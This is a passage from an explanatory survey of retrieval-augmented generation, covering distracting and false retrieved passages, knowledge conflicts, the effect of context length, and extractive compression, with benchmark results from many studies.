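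The effect was not general. It appeared for Llama 2 when the gold passage came last, next to the question. With the gold passage first, adding 14 random passages cut accuracy to 35.3%. Adding random text to the gold passage did not improve the Falcon model's accuracy in any position. Even in the favourable position, a single random passage lowered Llama 2's accuracy by almost 8 points, which is hard to explain if random text helps. Cuconasu and colleagues suggested that extra text might stop the model's attention from concentrating too narrowly. They found that attention was more spread out when they added random passages, but they did not consider this a definitive explanation.

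Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, reproduced the gain from adding random passages and traced most of it to the experimental set-up. The original prompt asked for an answer of at most five tokens, and the software cut off every reply at 15. With few documents, models were often cut off before they finished answering, or said the answer was missing when it was there. These failures became rarer as random passages were added. In an extreme case, Llama 3 scored 14.6% with the gold passage alone and 68.7% with 12 random passages. The first score was so low because the model had mostly filled in a blank template instead of answering.

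Mazuryk and colleagues then used each model's proper chat format, allowed 100 tokens and removed the restrictive instructions. Llama 2 scored 81.3% with the gold passage alone and 78.9% with 14 random passages. Llama 3 fell from 87.0% to 85.1%, and Qwen2.5 hardly changed. With a differently worded prompt, Qwen2.5 still gained about 2 points from random text, but the other models did not benefit consistently.

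Random passages therefore mostly do little harm. This is consistent with the harm from related passages, which often contain something that looks like an answer to the question, as random ones seldom do. The size of the harm in the 2024 study is less certain. Mazuryk and colleagues repeated the test of related passages only under the original conditions, so the same output limits may have exaggerated the 14-point loss from a single distractor. Amiraz and colleagues measured smaller losses.

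### Measurements on newer models

The strongest commercial models with published results handle distractors much better. Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) replaced key facts in the *PRGB Benchmark* documents with made-up values so that models could not answer from memory. They used three grades of noise: documents about distant subjects, documents about closely related subjects, and general documents whose facts might conflict with the specific one needed. Each question in the main test came with up to nine noise documents, mostly from the first two grades.

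On the English questions that required picking out a single fact, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.9%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 93.2% and GPT-4.1 84.0%. Some of the errors are clearly due to distraction. When asked when Mozart performed the Turkish March, GPT-4o answered with the date another document gave for a performance by the singer Bobby McFerrin. Other errors had a different cause. GPT-4 models tended to shorten dates to the month and year, which the scoring counted as wrong.

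A separate test used five noise documents each time but varied how distracting they were. In Chinese, Qwen2.5 7B fell from 95.3% when all five covered distant subjects to 80.8% with a harder mix. Qwen2.5-MAX, a much larger model, fell from 95.9% to 93.1%. In English, the two models lost about 4 points and 1 point respectively. The newest commercial models in the study date from 2025, and later ones may do better. Models that resist noise this well make fewer distraction errors for text cleaning to prevent, at least when the question needs only one fact.

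### Training the reader instead of cleaning the text

A developer can also leave the distractors in and train the model to answer correctly despite them. Amiraz and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama models on 800 questions with five passages each. In half the examples, one passage was relevant and four were highly distracting. In the other half, all five were distractors, but the models were still trained to give the correct answer. For comparison, they trained other copies on ordinary search results.

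Training on hard distractors raised accuracy by up to about 7.5 points over ordinary training. The largest gain was for Llama-3.2-3B on a question set called WebQuestions:

| Training passages | No relevant passage supplied | Relevant passage supplied | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search results | 20.7% | 55.1% | 42.1% |
| Hard distractors | 35.0% | 58.7% | 49.7% |

Most of the improvement came from questions where no passage contained the answer. The model must have got these right from memory or by guessing, so its extra correct answers are hallucinations, like "March 2001" from Passage B. When a relevant passage was present, the larger Llama-3.1-8B scored 59.8% on Natural Questions after training on hard distractors, compared with 62.4% after ordinary training and 56.7% with no training.

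Jin and colleagues trained a model to write a short analysis of which passages are relevant before it answers. This did better than training on answers alone. When asked which English chemist discovered the most elements, a model trained only on answers answered William Ramsay. The model trained to analyse first pointed to a passage that credits Humphry Davy with nine elements, and answered correctly. In effect, the model selects its own evidence, but its input still includes the full text while it answers.

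Training the reader requires access to the model's weights or a paid tuning service, and a developer has to repeat it for each new reader. A compressor works with any reader, but it has to identify distractors itself. Since the models Amiraz and colleagues tested tended to be misled by the same passages, a compressor built on a similar model may well keep the ones most likely to mislead the reader.

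## Retrieved passages that are false or contradict each other

Passage C is about the right tram line and answers the question directly, but its date, 2003, is wrong. If the reader model learned the correct date in training, the passage contradicts what it learned. If the search also returns Passage A, the two passages contradict each other as well. Shortening the text does not help unless the compressor can identify the false passage.

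### Why no fixed rule works

If a developer tells the model always to follow the retrieved text, which is largely the point of RAG, it will answer "2003" when given Passage C. If the model is told to trust its memory instead, it will answer correctly with Passage C if it learned "March 2001". But if it wrongly learned "1998", it will ignore the correct date in Passage A.

Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Astute RAG*, measured how often a model's memory and the retrieved text are each right when they conflict. They ran about 1,000 questions through Google Search and gave models ten passages for each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers with and without the passages conflicted on 19.2% of the questions. In those cases, memory was right 47.4% of the time and the retrieved text 52.6%, so always trusting one or the other would have given the right answer only about half the time.

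How much a correct document can help depends on the subject. In *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), GPT-4o answered 8.8% of questions about recent news correctly from memory and 97.1% when given a correct document. For Olympic records, it answered 62.8% correctly from memory.

A model's memory can also contain more than one answer to the same question. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) found that four open-weight models sometimes preferred an outdated fact even though they had also learned the newer one. Starting the prompt with a date recovered the newer fact in 61–81% of these cases. However, the researchers needed the right answers to identify these cases, and their automatic detector did little better than chance.

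### Benchmarks that plant false statements

Two benchmarks from 2024 test how models handle false text, but they reward opposite behaviour. In *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024), models must answer using only the supplied text. About 1,000 of its 4,900 problems are school science questions with a made-up text that supports a false answer, such as that wood is magnetic. Models are marked correct if they give that answer.

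GPT-4o scored 96.3% on these science questions without any text and 47.5% with the false text. The first score counts true answers as correct, while the second counts the false ones. Ming and colleagues present the result as a failure of faithfulness. A score of 47.5% is poor for a user who wants to know what a contract contains, but a higher score would be worse for a user who wants the truth.

Another 1,500 problems pair an original passage with an altered copy that supports a different answer, and the model should reply "conflict". GPT-4 models averaged 89.35% on these problems, and Microsoft's small Phi-3 models averaged 5.8%. On ordinary, consistent passages, the instruction to look for conflicts lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 90% to 85% and GPT-4o's from 85% to 83%.

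ClashEval counts the true answer as correct whether it comes from the document or the model's memory. It has 1,294 questions on six subjects, each with a document in which the researchers changed the answer by varying amounts. One question asks for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation, which the original document gives as 30 mg. GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It adopted the document's figure when that was 30 or 45 mg, but kept to 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg.

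The table covers cases where the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong:

| Model | Followed the false document | Kept its correct answer | Gave another answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 12.2% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 26.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 6.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 13.7% |

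When the document was right and their own answer was wrong, the models followed the document 79–90% of the time. They followed false documents less often when the error was larger or when they were more confident in their own answer. A plausible error such as "2003" is therefore more likely to mislead them than an implausible one such as "1803".

Wu and colleagues built a simple correction based on this link with confidence. The system answers once with the document and once without it, then compares the average probability the model assigned to the tokens of each answer. Answers given with a document nearly always have high probabilities, so the better version compares each answer's percentile among answers of the same kind. Among questions where either memory or the document was right, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%. However, its score on the study's measure of sticking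 to a wrong memory worsened from 2.1% to 8.5%. The method also requires access to token probabilities.

These models are long out of date. Newer benchmarks separate a model's stored knowledge from its use of a passage. *FutureBench* (2026) first asks each model the question without a passage, then supplies passages with evidence of varying quality, under prompts that prioritise different sources. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) uses questions that all five of its models can answer from memory, and checks whether they point out that the text contradicts what they learned. This matters because a user can't look into a conflict that the model settles without mentioning it.

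### Models with and without attention

One suspected reason models follow false text is that attention picks out matching information in the context without checking whether it is true. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, tested this by comparing small Pythia models, which use attention, with small Mamba models, which instead read the text in order and carry forward a fixed-size state. Both families learned from the same text collection and split text into tokens in the same way, so the researchers could form five pairs of similar size.

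They asked each model about 111 facts, such as capitals and chemical symbols, first without any text. They then added a text of unrelated true statements with one false line about the fact, for example that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The text had 9 or 31 lines, and the false line came at the beginning, middle or end. Other texts contained the true fact, to check that the model could read the planted line at all. The smallest pair often could not, so the researchers did not interpret its results. For the other four pairs, the table shows the results with 31-line texts:

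| Pair (Pythia / Mamba parameters) | Pythia repeated the false fact | Mamba repeated the false fact | Mamba kept its own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M / 370M | 94.6% | 50.8% | 20.1% |
| 1B / 790M | 97.3% | 70.9% | 21.0% |
| 1.4B / 1.4B | 96.4% | 29.4% | 67.6% |
| 2.8B / 2.8B | 95.5% | 76.3% | 21.6% |

When tested on recall without any text, by contrast, the largest Pythia model, which uses attention, and the largest Mamba model, which does not, each answered three of 200 hard questions correctly. These scores are so close to zero that the test could hardly have revealed a difference.

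On facts that both 2.8B models could already recall, Pythia repeated the false version in 264 of 279 cases and Mamba in 210, so differences in recall do not explain why Mamba repeated fewer false facts. An inability to extract answers from the text does not explain it either, because Mamba 2.8B found the true answer there for 7 of the 8 facts it could not recall. This second check is weaker for the 1.4B model, which showed the largest gap, because it had only six such facts to test and got four right.

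In the experiment, the same false line led to errors at very different rates in two families of models trained on the same data. The families differ in more than attention, so the result does not show that attention alone is responsible. Models like Mamba are known to be worse at copying from their context, so they may read a planted line less reliably when it conflicts with something they have learned. The prompts asked for answers based only on the text, so Pythia was also following instructions, and its answers would have counted as correct on FaithEval. All of the models had at most 3 billion parameters and no training to act as assistants, so the results may not carry over to the large models in commercial RAG systems.

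### When the system supplies the false text

False text can have causes other than a bad source. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) describes eight weeks of failures in a personal-assistant system that ran about 40 scheduled jobs. Four of the 22 documented incidents involved fabrication, and Wu traces all four to polluted context, meaning material that was unlabelled or should not have been there.

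In the clearest case, a nightly job had a model extract findings from about 290 notes and combine them into a digest. A malformed character made a request fail, and a logging mistake stored the error messages where the next step expected findings. The model turned these messages into an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a site for sharing AI models), and the system sent it to the user as a routine digest. The most important fix was to send log messages to a separate channel.

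In another case, the system saved an automatic alert in the chat history as if the assistant had written it. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied with made-up instructions for changing the computer's security settings.

The other two incidents fit the description less well. In one, a digest reported a software release that had not happened, after the system added a list of real research papers to the prompt without saying what it was for. In the other, the call to the model failed and a simple script output leftover headings as a weekly review, so no model wrote the false text. Wu and an AI assistant classified the incidents themselves, and all the incidents come from one system. The study shows that this kind of failure happens, but not how common it is.

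### Why relevance filtering keeps false passages

A relevance filter can remove true but irrelevant passages such as Passage B, but not Passage C, which is entirely relevant. Changing "2001" to "2003" in a passage leaves almost every word the same, so a score based on wording or meaning barely changes. Passage C also passes a sufficiency check.

Filtering could make things worse by hiding the conflict from the reader. An extractive compressor that keeps only the most direct answer might keep "The Harwick line opened to passengers in 2003" and drop Passage A, which begins with the end of construction.

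ClashEval offers some indirect evidence that surrounding text affects whether a model follows a retrieved document. When given one false document, GPT-4o replaced its correct answer with the false one 58.2% of the time. This fell to 38.3% when Wu and colleagues added four more documents on similar subjects. But the extra documents also made Claude Opus less likely to follow a correct document, with the rate falling from 90.1% to 77.8%. The researchers did not test using a compressor to remove the extra documents.

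When one retrieved passage gives a date as March 2001 and another gives it as 2003, a summary is safer if it includes both dates and names the source of each. If the summarising model picks one date without noting the conflict, it may replace the retrieved evidence with what it learned in training.

### Answering from each passage separately

To spot a false passage, a system has to compare it with something else. RobustRAG, which Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, compares it with the other passages. They designed it for deliberate poisoning, in which someone plants false passages for a retriever to find, but it can also work against honest mistakes. The version for short answers has four steps:

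1. The reader answers the question from each passage separately, or replies "I don't know" if the passage does not help.
2. A program extracts the keywords from each answer and counts each keyword once per answer, so a passage gains nothing by repeating itself.
3. The program keeps the keywords whose count reaches the smaller of αn and β, where n is the number of answers other than "I don't know". The default settings are α = 0.2 and β = 3.
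4. The model writes a final answer from these keywords, without seeing the passages again.

If six of ten passages lead to "2001", one leads to "2003" and three lead to "I don't know", n is 7 and the threshold is the smaller of 1.4 and 3. "2001" passes with a count of 6, and "2003" fails with a count of 1. If only Passages A and C give answers, n is 2 and the threshold is 0.4, so both dates pass and the model still has to choose. At these settings, the filter removes a keyword with a count of 1 only when more than five passages give an answer.

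Because each passage has limited influence, Xiang and colleagues can prove that some answers will stay correct. For example, when a multiple-choice question is decided by majority vote, k planted passages cannot overturn the correct answer if it leads by more than k votes among the genuine passages. For free text, the proof considers every set of keywords that an attacker could cause to survive.

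With ten passages and Mistral 7B as the reader, RobustRAG correctly answered 71% of 100 RealtimeQA questions about recent news, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. For 38% of the questions, its answer was guaranteed to be correct whatever a single planted passage contained. In two simulated attacks, ordinary RAG scored 5% and 16%, while RobustRAG scored 72% in both.

RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG, depending on the version and the task. Because the model reads one passage at a time, it also cannot combine facts from two passages, and Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that do not require this. The benefit also depends on the model. When Wang, Wan and colleagues compared methods on ordinary search results, RobustRAG raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 55.5% to 56.5% but lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 53.7% to 45.6%. Gemini often refused to answer when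 used with RobustRAG.

### Adding the model's own knowledge

Astute RAG treats the model's memory as one more source. The model first writes a short passage about the question from memory, or writes nothing if it has no reliable information. It then receives this passage with the retrieved ones, each labelled as memory or retrieval. It groups the passages that agree, separates those that conflict and drops the irrelevant ones. Finally, it proposes an answer from each group and picks the one it rates most reliable, based on where the information came from and how many passages support it.

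In one example, a model was asked who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*. A passage the model had written itself named Zachary Levi, but four retrieved documents named Jason Lee. The model gave Lee 95% confidence and Levi 25%, and correctly answered Lee.

Across four question sets, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 61.7% with Astute RAG, 55.5% with ordinary RAG and 54.5% without retrieval. The best competing method reached 58.8%. When the model's memory and the retrieved text conflicted and one was right, Astute RAG chose the correct one about 80% of the time. In another test, where none of the retrieved passages was helpful, ordinary RAG scored more than 50 points below the model without retrieval, while Astute RAG nearly matched it.

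Astute RAG can therefore protect what the model already knows, but it helps less with a company's private files. It also weakens the link between answers and sources. If the retriever finds only Passage C and the model answers "March 2001" from a passage it generated itself, that answer is another correct hallucination.

### When most sources are wrong

Comparing sources shows whether they agree, but they can agree on a false answer. If five websites copy the date in Passage C, RobustRAG counts five answers for 2003. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, the share of guaranteed answers fell to zero when five of the ten passages could be malicious. They note that even people could not answer reliably from such passages without other knowledge.

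Astute RAG can draw on knowledge from outside the retrieved passages, but this does not always help. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) tested ordinary RAG and Astute RAG on 200 questions that each had two correct answers, with one document for each answer. As they added up to three documents that supported the same false answer, the accuracy of both methods fell by 46%.

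Astute RAG also has trouble when sources disagree because the question is ambiguous. One question is about when Michael Jordan was born, and the documents cover both the basketball player (1963) and a professor (1956). Both dates are correct, but a method that looks for the single most reliable answer will drop one. On questions of this kind, GPT-4o-mini scored 51.5% with ordinary RAG and 15.0% with Astute RAG.

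Wang, Prasad and colleagues propose an alternative called MADAM-RAG. It gives each document to a separate copy of the model and summarises the copies' answers, which the copies can then revise over up to three rounds. This raised GPT-4o-mini's score on the same questions to 63.0%. The researchers' hardest test, RAMDocs, mixes questions that have several correct answers with false and irrelevant documents. An answer counts only if it includes every correct option and no false one. Llama 3.3 70B scored 32.6% with ordinary RAG, 31.8% with Astute RAG and 34.4% with MADAM-RAG.

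## The effect of length by itself

Suppose the search on the Harwick tram line returns Passage A, which gives the right date, and no misleading passages. Someone then adds 30,000 tokens of harmless text to the prompt. If the reader's answers get worse, length by itself harms them, and a compressor could help just by shortening the text.

### Padding a problem with harmless text

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested the effect of length on problems that models can often solve when the prompt is short. They split each problem into evidence, such as the facts of an arithmetic problem, and a question, then put filler between them. Three tasks came from standard tests: school arithmetic (GSM8K), multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) and short programming exercises (HumanEval). In the fourth, the model had to add up three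 variables from a list of 50. The main models were two small open ones, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

The first filler was a set of essays by the investor Paul Graham. In a separate run, the researchers asked the models to recite the evidence and question word for word, to check that they could still find them. With MMLU problems padded to 30,000 tokens, Llama recited 970 of 1,000 perfectly, about as many as without filler, but its accuracy on the problems fell by 24.2 points. Much of the drop in accuracy came early; by about 7,000 tokens, Llama's accuracy at adding variables had fallen from 96% to 37%, while its recital score had fallen by only 8 points. The recital test shows that a model can find the evidence when told to, but not that it did so while solving the problem.

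Essays might still distract a model, so the researchers replaced them with blank space. With 30,000 tokens of spaces, Llama lost 48 points on adding variables and 7 on GSM8K, and Mistral lost 30 on GSM8K. The evidence was also far from the question in these tests, so the researchers moved the spaces to the front and put the evidence right before the question. Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral up to 17.

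Finally, they masked the filler, which means they blocked the models from attending to it at all. The models then worked from the same evidence and question as in the short version, but the question kept the position it would have had after the filler. The table shows the effect of 30,000 masked tokens:

| Task | Llama, no filler | Points lost | Mistral, no filler | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
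| Adding variables | 97.0% | 50.0 | 66.0% | 34.0 |
| GSM8K | 86.1% | 19.6 | 64.5% | 15.1 |
| MMLU | 62.8% | 21.1 | 53.8% | 11.8 |
| HumanEval | 57.3% | 50.0 | 34.8% | 7.9 |

Even the smallest loss was 7.9 points. Llama lost 50 points on HumanEval with masked filler but only 19.4 with visible spaces, which is odd, because masking should do less harm than spaces if it removes every distraction.

The effects on commercial models were smaller and mixed. With spaces as filler, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 added the variables perfectly at every length. On GSM8K, GPT-4o lost 7.0 to 8.5 points, while Gemini gained 6.2 to 8.6. Both lost a little on MMLU, at most 2.1 points for GPT-4o and 3.9 for Gemini. On HumanEval, Gemini lost 11.0 points at 7,500 tokens but only 1.8 at 30,000, which is hard to attribute to length. The paper's Claude results look unreliable because the figures for two different tasks are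 identical.

All of these tests measure whether the model solved the problem, not how often it invented something. The failure in the paper's own example is a needless abstention, not a hallucination. The model is given that x1 is 100, that x2 equals x1 and that x3 is x2 + 46. Without filler, it answers 146. With 25,000 spaces, it works out that x2 is 100, then responds that it does not have the value of x2 and cannot answer.

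### Whether the filler was neutral

A prompt containing 30,000 spaces does not closely resemble retrieved text. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) compared blank and masked filler with visible text unrelated to the question. This neutral filler was random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence. The main task was very simple. One sentence in the prompt gave a four-digit code for a word such as "river", and the model had to complete the code.

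With this filler visible, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B got 96–100% of the codes right at every length from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. When Liu masked the same filler at 32,000 tokens, accuracy fell to about half. Masking therefore caused errors that the visible filler did not, so the drop in accuracy under masking is a poor measure of the effect of length.

Liu also reproduced the masking losses on MMLU, with drops of 11 to 18 points at 30,000 tokens for two other models. At 4,096 tokens, a comparison of different fillers on Qwen2.5-1.5B gave these results:

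| Filler | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Visible neutral text | 57.5% |
| The same text, masked | 53.9% |
| Visible spaces | 36.0% |

In one small model at one length, spaces did by far the most damage, although Du and colleagues had chosen them as the least distracting filler. Spaces had no such effect at 2,048 tokens. Still, the result casts doubt on the tests that used spaces, including the one that put the evidence next to the question.

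The essay test is harder to dismiss, because the filler was ordinary visible prose and the losses were large. Looking up a code is also much easier than solving a problem. Liu did not test visible neutral text on MMLU beyond 4,096 tokens, and accepts that length may still harm reasoning. Even on the code task, one of the five models, OLMo-2-1B, fell to 91% with only 2,048 tokens of neutral text. The filtering experiment by Gao and colleagues also suggests that length has a real effect, because removing random passages from a very long context helped almost as much as removing related ones.

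### Attention and position

One explanation for a length effect is dilution: even harmless tokens take a small share of the model's attention, which leaves less for the evidence. If one evidence token has a raw score that is d higher than the score of each of n filler tokens, its weight is

1 / (1 + n × e^−d)

If d is 10, the evidence gets a weight of 0.92 among 2,000 filler tokens, 0.42 among 30,000 and 0.10 among 200,000. If d is 14, the weight is still 0.86 among 200,000. Length therefore lowers the weight only a little when the model separates the evidence sharply from the rest, and more when the separation is weaker.

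Liu measured the attention weight on the evidence in 126,473 trials with five models. This weight accounted for 35–58% of the variation in how much the models' probability for the right code fell, while length accounted for 2–8%. Length varied only fourfold in these trials, which limits how much it could explain. The relation between weight and loss was also far from linear. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost almost nothing until the weight fell to about 0.35, and then its performance dropped steeply. These are correlations, since Liu did not change the attention weights to test whether accuracy changed.

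The other explanation is position. A model receives information about each token's position, and Du and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that training biases models towards some positions over others. Position can explain the losses caused by masked filler, but dilution cannot, because masked filler receives no attention. Masking leaves a gap of 30,000 positions with no visible text between the evidence and the question, and Liu argues that such a gap never occurs in training. An ordinary long prompt has visible text throughout, so the problem should be milder there. Position is also a weaker explanation for the losses when the evidence was right next to the question.

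### Evidence in the middle

The position of evidence in a long text can also matter. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues reported that models used information best when it was near the beginning or end of the prompt and worst when in the middle. *General Decision Models* (2026) found the same pattern in three newer models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and a decision model called Jev) with inputs of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. Jev's accuracy fell to 80.4% when the supporting sentence was near the middle.

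The effect of position depends on the task. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) planted a sentence at 11 different positions in a long text and found no notable difference between them. In another task, models copied a long run of one repeated word containing a single different word, such as "apples" among thousands of "apple". They were most likely to put the different word in the right place when it came near the start.

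### The same question with 300 tokens or 113,000

Chroma makes search software for AI applications, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long prompts work badly. Its report covers 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The Chroma test most relevant to summarising used 306 questions about long chat histories. Each model answered every question twice, once with the full history of about 113,000 tokens and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. Letting the models reason step by step improved both scores, but scores with the short version were still higher.

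This comes close to directly testing the second premise of the case for summarising, that a reader makes fewer errors when the same evidence is in a shorter text. It does not isolate length, because some of the long histories also contained distractors. Chroma also made the short versions from existing labels of the relevant parts and adjusted them by hand. A compressor would have to find those parts itself, so the gap is the most that a very good one could gain.

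Some of the extra errors were abstentions rather than invented answers. The gap was widest for Claude models, largely because they abstained more on the full histories. For example, when asked how many days passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the chat did not give the dates, although it did.

In its planted-sentence tests, Chroma kept the question and the planted sentence the same and added more irrelevant text. Accuracy fell as the text grew, and it fell faster when the question's wording was less like the sentence's. Dilution would produce this pattern if a looser match gets a lower attention score. Puzzlingly, all 18 models did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding essays than when it left them intact, and the report does not explain why.

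### Fabrication in long document collections

Testing whether models invent more when the input is longer requires questions that the input does not answer. Roig (2026), who works for Kamiwaza AI, put such questions to 35 open-weight models in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*

The method, called RIKER, starts from a database of invented people, companies and contracts. A program uses templates to write documents from the database, so their contents are known exactly. Some questions are about a person or company that appears nowhere in the documents. Others are about a detail that a particular document lacks, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause. Any specific answer to these questions is a fabrication, so a program can count fabrications without a second model as judge.

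Roig ran each model eight times at each of four settings for randomness. These are the lowest fabrication rates that some of the models achieved at any setting:

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | Not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 12.20% | 16.88% | 27.52% |
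| GLM 4.7 | 16.27% | 10.42% | 46.73% |
| Qwen3 4B (2507) | 25.30% | 29.79% | 26.02% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.08% | 38.82% | 43.29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.98% | 32.15% | Not tested |

GLM 4.5 had the lowest hallucination rate of any model at 32,000 tokens, 1.19%. It does not support 200,000-token inputs, where Qwen3 Next had the lowest rate, 10.25%. Qwen3 Next's rate rose by only about 3 points between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens, while GLM 4.6's rose from 7% to almost 70%.

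All 11 models that Roig tested at 200,000 tokens had a higher fabrication rate at that length than at 32,000, though Qwen3 4B barely changed. From 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, the rate fell for 7 of 26 models. Some of these were weak models, such as Llama 3.1 8B, whose overall accuracy also dropped. GLM 4.7 also fabricated less at 128,000 tokens, but much more at 200,000.

Models that were similarly good at finding facts also differed in how often they made up answers. At 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B both answered about 90% of the questions whose answer was in a single document. When the documents contained no answer, GLM 4.5 Air made one up 3.37% of the time and Llama 49.50%. A developer who tests only whether a model finds the right passage would not notice this difference.

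The study does not show that length itself causes fabrication, because the longer inputs also contain more documents. In an earlier study with the same method, *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025), the collection grew from 110 documents at 32,000 tokens to 637 at 200,000. The documents were leases, sales reports and staff evaluations written from templates. With a longer input, a model asked about a tenant who doesn't exist therefore receives many more leases that look relevant and could distract it. The models also received the whole collection, whereas a RAG system would normally pass on only a few documents.

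The earlier study is less reliable on fabrication at short lengths. It found that Qwen3 Next had a fabrication rate of 40.9% at 32,000 tokens and 9.6% at 128,000, while the 2026 study found 7.04% and 7.99%. Only about a tenth of the 110 questions in the shortest test were designed to catch fabrication, and Roig thinks this small sample probably explains the high figure.

### Newer models

Newer models can look up facts in long inputs with little loss, but length still hurts their performance on harder tasks. *LEAPS* (2026) compared performance at 8,000 and 128,000 tokens. Recall stayed fairly steady, while tracking of changing information declined smoothly. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, mostly with about 128,000 tokens. They did well on several of the basic tasks, but their scores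 fell sharply as the tasks became harder.

Ten retrieved passages of a few hundred tokens each total only a few thousand tokens, far below these lengths. Length alone is therefore a weak reason to summarise them for a leading model that has to find one fact. It is a stronger reason for small models like those Du and colleagues tested, which lost much of their accuracy within 7,000 tokens, and for agents that collect text over many searches.

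Even the leading models do worse as the input grows towards a million tokens. In *ATLAS*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models at lengths from 8,000 to one million tokens. The table gives average scores out of 100 on three basic skills: retrieving items, combining scattered facts and reasoning in several steps.

| Model | Average up to 128,000 tokens | Average up to 1 million tokens |
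|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.4 | 78.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 77.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.4 | 66.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 82.5 | 56.6 |

The second column averages over all the lengths, so scores at a million tokens are probably even lower. Retrieval was one of the skills that fell most, with Gemini 3.1 Pro's average dropping from 85.0 to 49.7. Some of the weaker models in the study could not accept a million tokens, so the test software cut out the middle of the text. Part of their decline therefore comes from missing evidence.

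Scores for two later Anthropic models suggest the loss is shrinking at these lengths. In GraphWalks, one of the tests Huang and colleagues used, the model must trace connections through a long list of links. Agentpedia, a website that credits the figures to Anthropic's documentation, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 at 256,000 tokens and 68.1 at one million, while Mythos 5 scored 91.1 and 79.4. A longer GraphWalks prompt also contains a larger network, so the remaining drop reflects a harder problem as well as a longer text.

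## Selecting evidence word for word

Extractive compression, the simplest way to shorten retrieved text, deletes part of the text and leaves the rest unchanged. It cannot add a date that the passages do not contain, but it can delete a date the reader needs.

### Split, score, keep, reorder

Most extractive compressors work in four steps:

1. A program splits each passage into sentences.
2. A model scores each sentence by how useful it is for answering the question.
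3. The program keeps every sentence that scores above a threshold, or the best ones up to a fixed budget, such as three sentences.
4. It puts the kept sentences back in their original order and sends them to the reader.

Suppose the retriever ranks Passage B first, followed by a longer version of Passage A, and the model gives these invented scores:

| Passage | Sentence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| B | A neighbouring line opened in 1999. | 0.55 |
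| A | The Harwick line runs from the docks to the university. | 0.30 |
| A | Construction ended in 1998. | 0.40 |
| A | It carried passengers from March 2001. | 0.90 |
| A | The depot employs 140 people. | 0.05 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the reader receives "A neighbouring line opened in 1999. It carried passengers from March 2001." Both sentences are exact copies, but the compressor has dropped the sentence that names the Harwick line, so "it" seems to mean the neighbouring line. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 brings back the name, but also the distracting 1998 date.

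Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *EXIT* that removing the sentences between the selected ones can occasionally leave incoherent text. One remedy is to keep the title of every passage. The title "Harwick tram line", for example, makes the sentence about March 2001 clear again. Another remedy is to have the model read the whole passage when it scores each sentence, so that it can learn which sentences belong together.

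Chirkova, Formal and colleagues (2025), in *Provence*, tested whether their model had learned this. They inserted two-sentence answers into Wikipedia passages, such as "Experiments were conducted using a library. Its name is Bergen." The model usually kept both sentences and dropped the rest of the passage. It did worse when the answer came at the very start or end of the passage, where its training data had few examples. The test used only five questions.

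### Training the scorer

The main difference between these systems is how they learn which sentences are useful. Wang, Araki and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Filter Context for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, introduced a system called FILCO and compared three ways of picking the best sentence for each training question:

- Answer match: take the first sentence that contains the reference answer. This can pick a sentence such as "The mayor resigned in March 2001", which contains the date by accident.
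- Word overlap: take the sentence that shares the most words with the answer or, in fact-checking, with the claim.
- Probability gain: take the sentence that most raises the probability a model gives to the right answer. If the model gives "March 2001" a probability of 0.1 without a sentence and 0.6 with it, the sentence scores 6.

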